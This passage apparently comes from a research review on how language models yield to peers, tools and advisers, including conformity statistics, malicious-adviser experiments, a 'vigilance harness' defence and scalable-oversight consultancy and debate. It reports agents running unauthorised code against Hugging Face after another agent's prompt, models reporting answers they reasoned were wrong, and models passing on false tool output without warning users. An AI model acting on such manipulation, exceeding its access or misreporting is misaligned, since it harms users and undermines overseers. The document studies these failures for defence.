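| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 90% | 97% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | 74% | 92% |

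A model that always copied the group would have the group's accuracy, so it would break even when the group was as accurate as the model itself. Most of the 74% break-even point therefore comes from the model's own 70% accuracy, and only four points come from its being easier to mislead than to correct. Gemma has the highest break-even point because it almost never accepts a correction, but it also stands to lose the least accuracy. If the group were right half the time, a 70% accurate model with Gemma's rates would lose about 6 points, and one with Qwen's rates would lose about 19.

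The reliability of a unanimous group can be very different from that of a single peer. Suppose six peers each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all six agree, they are right 92% of the time. Six identical copies of one such peer would still be right only 60% of the time.

Real models also tend to miss the same questions as their peers, which breaks the independence assumption. The effect on the break-even point is small. Let D be the share of questions on which the model is right and the group is wrong. Without assuming independence, the change in accuracy is

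B(U − A) − (H − B)D

With the average rates, H − B is only 0.114, so a model with 70% unaided accuracy breaks even at a value of U between 70% and 75%. This holds regardless of how its errors overlap with the group's, as long as the revision rates stay the same.

Those rates vary between experiments. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that correct peers influenced them more than incorrect peers did. The last column of the table applies the formula to a model with 70% unaided accuracy, but only for comparison, since these models got about 37% right on GPQA and 9% on SimpleQA.

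| Test | Right answers given up to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers | Break-even if 70% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82% | 94% | 67% |

A break-even point below 70% means the model can gain from peers less accurate than itself. This can happen when the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as it should if it is less sure of its wrong answers. Models are therefore easier to mislead than to correct on average across the four small models, but not in this larger group. In both experiments, wrong peers could make models give up a large share of their right answers.

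### What makes a model yield

Models are more likely to give in to wrong peers on subjects they know less about. Hussain and Nielbo averaged results from 23 models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and found a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy in a subject and conformity to wrong peers. More accurate models also conformed less, but model size made no difference. Earlier studies reviewed by Qu and colleagues found that models revise their answers more often when their confidence is low.

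Some of the correct answers that models give up are lucky guesses. To account for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these answers and 73.4% of the rest. On GPQA, they overturned 34.4% of the answers kept after one peer disagreed, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

The number of peers matters more than how sure they sound. The table shows the share of correct answers that models dropped in favor of their peers' wrong answer.

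| What the model reads | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Unanimous wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Peers were less persuasive on all three tests when they expressed certainty. Adding a one-line reason made them slightly more persuasive, which suggests that the experiment by Qu and colleagues, which used bare answers, didn't greatly understate the harm that wrong peers can do. Hussain and Nielbo didn't test whether reasons make right peers more helpful.

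Labels can sway a model even when they carry no information about who is right. Qu and colleagues gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader". With mixed peers, this raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. In a second test, the peers with titles backed one answer and the rest backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to their answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each added title also meant one more peer backing that answer, so the test can't separate the effect of titles from that of more peers agreeing.

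Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied whether the peers belonged to the model's own group. They showed twelve open models a wrong answer that all seven peers had given. When neither the model nor its peers had a group label, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model its own group and labelled the peers.

| Grouping | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
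|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours (blue or green) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The increase for peers from the model's own family could be chance, but the drop for peers labelled as GPT is too large to be chance. An arbitrary colour had at least as much influence as the model family. The models gave agreement within their own family at least as much weight as agreement among unlabelled peers, although a careful reasoner would give it less, since related models are likely to share errors.

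People are much less likely to conform when even one other person gives the right answer. In Asch's experiments, such an ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such drop for models when the ally came from the same group as the wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. But Hussain and Nielbo, who used no group labels, found that conformity was 7.5 points lower on MMLU and 16 points lower on SimpleQA when one peer gave the right answer.

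Models don't always prefer the opinions of other AI systems. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that four models were influenced more by human experts than by other language models. Soffer and colleagues described the human peers in their study only as participants, so claimed expertise may explain why the results differ.

### How updating departs from Bayes' rule

A peer's disagreement is often good evidence of a mistake, so a model that conforms isn't necessarily reasoning badly. To test whether models give advice the right weight, researchers need to know how sure the model was and how reliable its adviser is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that provides both.

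A model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its output probabilities. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and stated accuracy.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and hears from an adviser that is 70% accurate. By Bayes' rule, it should become 90% sure if the adviser agrees and 63% sure if the adviser disagrees. Agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3, and disagreement divides them by the same factor. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to disagreement compared with agreement. A model with this bias can drop an answer it should keep under Bayes' rule.

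The experiment also found a bias toward keeping the first answer. The researchers sometimes hid the model's first answer before asking for its final one. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. Some changes in the hidden condition are due to chance, because the researchers sampled the answers randomly. When the model could see its first answer, it never switched if the adviser agreed or gave no answer. All its changes therefore came from the third of trials in which the adviser disagreed, and it switched in about 39% of those.

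Developers can influence how easily advice changes a model's answer by choosing whether the model sees its first answer. But the models that Qu and colleagues tested gave up most of their correct answers even though those answers were still in the conversation.

### Newer models and trusted tools

Stronger models have the same problem in some settings. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long system log, and the prompt suggested a wrong code. In some conditions, the researchers also told the model that a team of other AI models had already agreed on the wrong code and would review its answer, though no reviewers took part.

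The researchers placed this task inside texts from three benchmarks, using the texts only as background. The table shows accuracy with no reviewers and with two reviewers who agree on the wrong code.

| Model | SWE-bench text (software issues) | GAIA text (assistant tasks) | Multi-Challenge text (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% → 23% | 100% → 43% | 98% → 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 83% | 97% → 59% | 87% → 59% |
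| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 52% → 50% |

The wrong code was present in every condition, so the drops in accuracy come from the statement that others had agreed on it. A single reviewer with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge text, accuracy fell to 25%. GPT-5.4 also sometimes failed without conforming. On the same text with two reviewers, it adopted the wrong code in 57% of runs and gave no correct answer in most of the others.

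Shehata and Li argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right code and then reported the wrong one. On the SWE-bench text with two reviewers, its written reasoning earned 68% of the maximum score for citing the three facts, but its accuracy was 23%. This is weak evidence because the score measures which facts the reasoning cites, not whether it reaches the right code, and reasoning that cites none of them still earns 20%.

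Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, from a program that runs code and from a second language model that summarised documents. When one Qwen reasoning model adopted a false calculation, its reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% of cases and the correct value in 73%. For a second Qwen reasoning model, the figures were 96% and 64%. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false results included a warning to the user.

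The document summaries are the closest of the three to advice from another model. Models repeated a false claim from a summary 40.1% of the time. Even when they had answered correctly from memory, they adopted the false claim 26.8% of the time. In a harder test with questions about long documents, that figure reached 91.9%. The models had no access to the source text in the summary test, so relying on a summary was reasonable unless it contradicted a correct answer they could give without it.

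Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 plausible but false search results. All four adopted them about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to invented reviewers therefore doesn't guarantee that later Claude models will resist other kinds of false information.

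Whether a model adopts false information can depend heavily on how the information reaches it. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from a tool the models had called, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The source was not the only difference between the conditions, since models with the tool could also call it again. Still, a test with answers pasted into the prompt may badly underestimate how much an agent will trust its tools.

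In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that an agent deferred almost completely to a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agent sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could request the network's prediction. With Qwen2.5-7B making the decisions, the agent's answer matched the network's at least 97.6% of the time. In 83% of cases, it requested only the prediction, without a second score that could warn of likely errors.

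Much of this deference was sensible, because the network was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B working without tools. But among papers whose citations mostly link them to papers on the same subject, the network was right 71% of the time, while a separate agent that looked up the subjects of linked papers was right 81% of the time. The prompt told the agents to consult their tools before answering, so the experiment shows how they used the network's prediction, not whether they would have chosen to ask for it.

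Agreement with the network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. The paper concludes that stronger models defer more, but all of its models are small. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false results from tools less often, though this did not hold for every tool.

### Attempted remedies

Asking a model to think harder makes it less willing to change its answer, whether the change would be good or bad. In one test, Qu and colleagues had models reason step by step in both rounds. In another, they asked models at the end to reflect on the whole conversation. The table averages results with and without authority titles, so the first row differs slightly from the rates above. The last column again uses the break-even formula.

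| Prompt | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers | Break-even if 70% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% | 74% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% | 72% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% | 74% |

Both methods prevented many harmful revisions, but they left the break-even point almost unchanged. They reduce the harm from unreliable peers but also the benefit from reliable ones. Reflection mostly led models to return to their first answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's earlier argument stayed in the conversation, and Qu and colleagues suggest that models kept following it even when it was wrong.

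Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in five methods that ask for an immediate answer. With the strongest published one, a version of reflection, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. They wrote one of the five prompts to avoid this problem, telling models to judge the answer on its merits and change it only for a reason they could name. Models then kept 4.9 points more of their right answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer corrections. The researchers explain that right and wrong peers look the same to a model that has no other evidence. An instruction can change how much the model trusts its peers overall, but it can't help the model identify which ones are right.

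Reasoning before answering helped models both keep right answers and accept corrections when they could work out the answer themselves. On 20 MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. It made no clear difference on the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall. On GPQA, where these models rarely complete a correct derivation, reasoning did not improve the trade-off between keeping right answers and accepting corrections. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the three tests, so the result needs checking on new data. Still, it suggests that models need an independent way to check an answer more than they need encouragement to stand firm.

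Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to wrong answers given by unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. They tested only majorities that were wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the models also became harder to correct.

Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents with tools to check conflicting results with further tool calls. It reduced the adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0% and of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no change in accuracy when the tools were right. Telling models to compare results with what they already knew worked better for false search results and summaries, but it lowered accuracy by three to four points when those sources were right. Models responded only weakly to information about reliability, adopting 70.3% of false search results labelled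 as low reliability and 74.9% of those labelled as high reliability.

Training can reward a model both for resisting false information and for accepting true information. Yang and colleagues did this with three open models, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Adoption of false results fell from 83.1% to 80.6% for Qwen3-30B, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy with true results barely changed. A second method trained the models to prefer responses that resisted false results over those that adopted them. It reduced adoption in all three models, by at most 4.7 percentage points, and slightly lowered their accuracy with true results.

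## What happens when an adviser sets out to mislead?

An honest adviser makes mistakes when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, but one trying to make the deciding model fail may argue for a wrong answer even when it could answer correctly. It can choose which questions to mislead on, fit its argument to the deciding model, and mix true claims with false ones.

An adviser can do more damage without being wrong more often if it chooses which questions to give wrong advice on. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly alone and gives up 60% of its right answers when an adviser contradicts them. The adviser gives wrong advice on 20% of questions. If its errors are independent of the model's, wrong advice meets a right answer on 14% of questions, and harmful revisions lower the model's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. If the adviser gives the same amount of wrong advice, but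 only on questions the model would have got right, harmful revisions lower accuracy by 12 points. The adviser could also give good advice on 99 routine code changes and bad advice on the one that opens a security hole, or earn the model's trust before misleading it.

A liar's advice can still be informative. On a question with two options, an adviser that always lies is as useful as one that always tells the truth, because the listener can pick the opposite answer. The listener can be misled when it doesn't know which kind of adviser it has.

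### A malicious adviser in three environments

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent models in this situation. The paper opens with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the company, but it ran unauthorised code after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set an artificial six-minute deadline.

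The experiment used three environments. In Web Navigation, a model follows links between websites to find a safe game download, and fails if it reaches a virus or runs out of moves. In Online Commerce, it picks the best of four listings for an item, one of which is a scam. In Code Merging, it chooses among four proposed code changes, only one of which properly fixes a security flaw. The websites and listings came from real sites, including real scams and viruses.

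GPT-5 played the adviser, receiving the correct solution and writing one or two sentences of advice before each decision. The researchers told it either to argue for the best choice or to steer the deciding model away from that choice. They told the deciding model only that it would see what another player thought it should do.

| Environment | Tasks | Success alone | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
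|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online Commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code Merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, a 57% relative decline, while benevolent advice raised it by 19.9 points. In Online Commerce, models given malicious advice did slightly worse than they would have by picking a listing at random. A model that responds to advice this way and can't distinguish the two kinds of adviser benefits from reading advice only if more than about 67% of its advisers are benevolent.

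The direction of these effects is clear, but their size is uncertain because there were only 24 different tasks. The average gives the three environments equal weight, so each of the four web tasks counts two and a half times as much as a task from either of the other environments. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in Web Navigation and only from 70% to 60% in Code Merging, but the Web Navigation drop amounts to three tasks.

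Robinson and colleagues also report no statistically significant correlation between a model's success when working alone and its success under malicious advice. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 pairings of model and environment, but with so few pairings, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. The experiment shows that skill doesn't guarantee resistance to malicious advice, but not that the two are unrelated.

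The researchers repeated the test on ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Malicious advice lowered the success rate from 66.7% by 20 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 18.3 points. Malicious advice did less harm here than in the other environments.

Both advisers were unusually well informed, since GPT-5 had the correct answer every time. An ordinary helpful adviser would help less, and an ordinary hostile one would sometimes argue against a wrong answer by mistake. GPT-5 also misled the models because its prompt told it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examined whether models try to persuade without such an instruction. Further training on persuasive texts about harmless topics made a model more likely to try to persuade on controversial and harmful ones. Adjusting a model's internal activations to bring out particular personality traits had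 no reliable effect.

### Could the models see that the advice was bad?

Robinson and colleagues next asked each model to rate the adviser's recommended action on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best action available). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and benevolent ones 0.54. All six models rated the benevolent adviser's actions higher on average.

The models could therefore often recognise a bad action when asked to judge it, yet they took such actions when an adviser recommended them. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust the adviser too readily, not because they can't evaluate its plans. Yang and colleagues saw a similar gap when models noticed a conflict in their reasoning but still used a tool's false result.

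In some cases, the ratings were less useful than the averages suggest. In Web Navigation, models rated bad links −0.62 and good links only +0.05. They could rank good links above bad ones, but a rating near zero was little help in deciding whether to click. Claude Opus 4.8 gave malicious recommendations an average rating of only −0.17.

The results may also have causes other than too much trust. The prompts told models to reply with only a link number or a letter, which may have discouraged them from weighing the advice. Some trust was reasonable, too, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the adviser might be hostile. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback taught models to go along with others, but they didn't test this.

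### Judging the action without the argument

If models can judge an action but lose that judgment when they read an argument for it, one remedy is to keep the argument away from the decision. Robinson and colleagues built a system that does this, which they call a vigilance harness. It makes three separate calls to the model before each decision:

- The first call reads the advice and reduces it to an action, such as merging a particular code change.
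- The second call rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. This rating is v.
- The third call chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

The harness also keeps an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ (lambda), which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the recommendation if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is benevolent:

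P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The estimate moves only part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

The constant α (alpha) is 0.5 in the experiments. The factor |v| means that a rating near zero barely changes the estimate.

In the last step, if the adviser and the third call chose the same action, the harness takes it. If they chose different actions, it follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ (tau), an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

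Suppose τ is 0.7 and the model rates the adviser's first recommendation at 0.8. Then P is 0.9 and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.66, so the harness still follows the model's own choice. If the next recommendation also gets 0.8, λ rises to 0.77 and the harness starts following the adviser. It switches without checking whether either recommendation worked. It also never rates the model's own choice, so it can't compare the two actions directly.

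Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning in the prompt. The warning said that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that the model should follow it only if it believed it was correct.

| Method | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Read advice, no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Read advice with a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
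| Vigilance harness | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points that models had lost to malicious advice, twice as much as the warning did. But it also removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points that benevolent advice had added. With the harness, models scored 2.7 points higher than if they had ignored all advice when the adviser was benevolent, and 4.2 points lower when it was malicious. The harness protected models mainly by returning them to their own choices, which they could have made without an adviser or the extra calls.

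Robinson and colleagues attribute the lost gains only to the models' high success rates, which leave little reason to follow advice. The formula for updating λ is another obstacle. Tasks in Online Commerce and Code Merging consist of one decision, so if λ starts at 0.5 for each task, its single update can raise it to 0.75 at most, even when the model gives the advice a perfect rating. Grok 4.5 succeeded alone on 76.7% of the code tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B on 80% of the commerce tasks. Both rates exceed 0.75, so with τ set to them, the harness could never let either model follow an adviser that disagreed with it.

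The researchers also tried fixed values of τ, and the results fit this account. The table shows averages across the two environments with one decision per task.

| Setting | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31.3% | 95.0% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | 56.7% | 96.7% |
| τ = the model's own success rate | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| τ = 0.8 | 66.7% | 69.2% |

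A single update can't lower λ below 0.25, so with τ at 0.2 the harness followed every adviser. With τ at 0.8, it followed none that disagreed with the model, and success stayed close to the 67.2% that models reached alone.

With τ at 0.5, the harness follows the adviser in these tasks whenever the model gives the recommended action a positive rating. This rule kept the whole benefit of good advice and recovered about 70% of the loss from bad advice. A model using it would do better than alone if just over a quarter of its advisers were benevolent. However, the setting looks good partly because it was chosen after seeing the results of 20 tasks. In Web Navigation, the same setting cut success to 33.3% even with a benevolent adviser, probably because models rated good links close to zero.

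The accuracy of the ratings limits how well the harness can protect models. In Sokoban, where models were worse at spotting bad plans, the plain warning protected them better than the harness did. The warning also uses fewer tokens, but in Code Merging it raised success under malicious advice by only 0.8 points, compared with 22.5 for the harness.

### Consultants who argue for the wrong side

Earlier experiments with misleading advisers came from research on scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. In consultancy, a set-up that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model argues for an answer while a weaker judge questions it and then decides. In the 2024 experiments, the judge chose between two answers, and the consultant argued for the right one half the time and the wrong one half the time. A judge that always agreed with the consultant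 would therefore be right 50% of the time, and only the content of the argument could help it do better.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about short science-fiction stories that the consultant could read but the judge couldn't. Software checked whether the consultant's quotations appeared in the text. Model judges were correct 54% of the time, averaged over consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 78%, compared with 60% without help.

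These averages can hide a large loss of accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Model judges were probably correct more than 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. If so, they must have been correct less than 48% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, which is below their unaided accuracy. Human judges also struggled when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but their accuracy in those cases could be below 60% only if it was above 96% when the consultant argued for the right one. The comparison with unaided human judges is rough because they answered different questions.

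Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence of harm in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which tested consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. On the one task with images, the judge did significantly worse with a consultant than alone, even though the consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases. Judges generally scored high when the consultant was right, so the wrong consultants must have pulled this judge well below its unaided accuracy. Judge and consultant were the same model on this task, so an adviser can mislead a judge without being more capable than it.

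Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it was wrong, judges did even worse than with consultants that had to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a consultant's own mistakes fall on harder questions, where the judge is less able to notice them. A single honest mistake can therefore mislead more than a single lie, but a malicious adviser is more dangerous overall because it can also mislead on the easier questions, which an honest one would have answered correctly.

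Judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had a consultant write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the one that another model found most convincing. This helped consultants on the wrong side more than those on the right side. Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts didn't help, presumably because every verdict relied on the same misleading argument.

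Consultants often misled people without inventing anything. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. Many consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Trusting a consultant who gave no plausible evidence contributed to only 14% of the errors.

This limits what a vigilance harness could do. In Online Commerce and Code Merging, the model can see all the options and rate the recommended one for itself. A judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for a rating, even if the system carefully separates the rating from the argument. Still, one result from Khan and colleagues supports the separation. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only verified quotations than when they saw such quotations alongside arguments, because free argument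 helped the wrong side.

Both 2024 studies tested a remedy called debate, in which a second model argues for the opposite answer. In the story task, debate raised accuracy to 76% for model judges and 88% for people. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy across their tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

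More recent work returns to the single adviser, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the exchange between person and model as an interactive proof, a mathematical setting in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. It looks for conditions under which the person can check the answer without seeing how the model produced it.

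### Deception Chess

In *Deception Chess*, a series on the online forum LessWrong that began in November 2023, a weak player faced a stronger computer opponent with help from three human advisers, one honest and two deceptive. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers. Unlike the models in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, the player knew that some of the advice was meant to mislead. Following the majority would have been unsafe, because the two deceptive advisers could support the same bad move.

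A second game used the same mix of advisers with a new player. Two games are far too few to estimate how often honest advice wins. A full game takes a long time and produces only one result, and the player can work out who is lying by watching how earlier suggestions turn out. The organiser also proposed using separate chess puzzles with anonymous suggestions, which would give more results and make it harder to identify the liars from their past advice.

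## When does discussion among well-meaning models do worse than one model alone?

Models can also do worse together than alone when all of them are trying to help. A team has to divide its computing among its members, who may misunderstand one another or talk each other out of right answers. So a team's low score doesn't prove that its members gave each other bad advice.

### Teams with the same budget as one agent

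Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. They tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and one of these five designs. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports that average changes relative to the single agent's success rate ranged from an 80.8% gain to a 70.0% loss.

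In one design, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, three agents debated for three rounds. A third design used a coordinator to direct three agents and combine their work. A hybrid design also let those agents message each other. The table shows average success rates for all but the hybrid.

| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Debate | Coordinator |
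|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 32% | 28% |

The 70% loss on PlanCraft came from separate agents that exchanged no messages, so bad advice can't have caused it. The tasks were a poor fit for a team. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three steps. A coordinated team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

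Averaged over the six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46% of the time. Splitting the work among separate agents lowered this to 38%, and letting the agents debate brought it back to 46%. But the separate agents did not vote to settle their differences, so a better way of combining their outputs might have recovered some of the loss without discussion.

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the harm to dividing a fixed token budget among too many turns. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design, while the number of turns rose from 7.2 for one agent to 26.1 for debate. On those figures, the average turn shrank from about 670 tokens to about 180. But they also describe the extra turns as using up to 6.2 times as many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets.

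### Does the benefit end at 45%?

According to the preprint, extra agents stop helping once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. The journal version reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

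The preprint's results for those two benchmarks give a similar figure, with the rule holding in 17 of 18 pairings of model and benchmark, if a team counts as helpful whenever the best of the four designs beats the single agent. But the best of four scores can easily beat the single agent's by luck, especially since each score covers only 20 tasks, which makes one task worth five points.

For debate alone, the rule holds in 13 of the 18 pairings. Debate beat the single agent in only one of the nine pairings at or above 45%, and in five of the nine below it. The rule is therefore more reliable for deciding against debate than for deciding to use it.

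Luck can also make the rule look more accurate than it is. A single agent that has a bad run is more likely both to score below 45% and to lose to a team, even if the team is no better. The benchmark averages in the table are a broader check, and for debate they fit the rule in four of six cases. One exception is Workbench, where debate helped even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

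The statistical model behind the threshold explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains about 36% (R² = 0.360). The term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

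The 94% and the modest R² are consistent because a rule can predict the direction of an effect more accurately than its size. The fitted model also correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse with three newer AI models on BrowseComp-Plus, where it always predicted that the hybrid team would perform best, and the hybrid never did.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

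Even with an ample budget, discussion may not make its participants more accurate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that most of the gain from debate comes from collecting several answers and voting. Their proof represents an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer. The agent picks each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

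Let r be the weight on the right answer and s the total of all the weights, so the agent's chance of being right is p = r/s. Suppose it reads n answers, including its own, and c of them are right. Its new chance of being right is

(r + c) / (s + n)

If all the agents have the same chance p, an average of np answers will be right. Since r equals sp, the expected new chance is

(sp + np) / (s + n) = p

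Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of being right. It then reads five answers. If four of them are right, its chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Its average chance over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

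Under the same assumptions, discussion can make the final vote less accurate. A majority vote among five such agents is right 68.3% of the time before they read each other's answers and 66.7% after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of debate. It stayed roughly level on most tests, though Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. These measurements start after the first exchange, so they leave out its effect, which can be large. In arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B got 81% right alone but only 54% after the first round. A vote among five answers given before any debate was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds.

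The way researchers extract answers can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. When the agents had to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

### When discussion can raise accuracy

The proof assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as accurate as the agent itself. Suppose instead that one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and each has a total weight of 10. After each reads both answers, their expected accuracies are 77% and 43%. The average is still 60%, but the stronger agent has lost as much accuracy as the weaker one has gained. A deciding model that updates in this way should therefore consult only advisers that are more accurate than it is.

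Confidence can also change the average. In the proof, an agent with a larger total weight changes its mind less. If the stronger agent has a total weight of 20 and the weaker one 5, their expected accuracies become 78% and 46%, and the average rises to 62%. If the weaker agent has the larger total weight, the average falls to 58%. Giving confident agents more influence therefore helps only if they tend to be right. *The Cost of Consensus* found extreme overconfidence in all three small models it tested, and debate made their confidence less informative.

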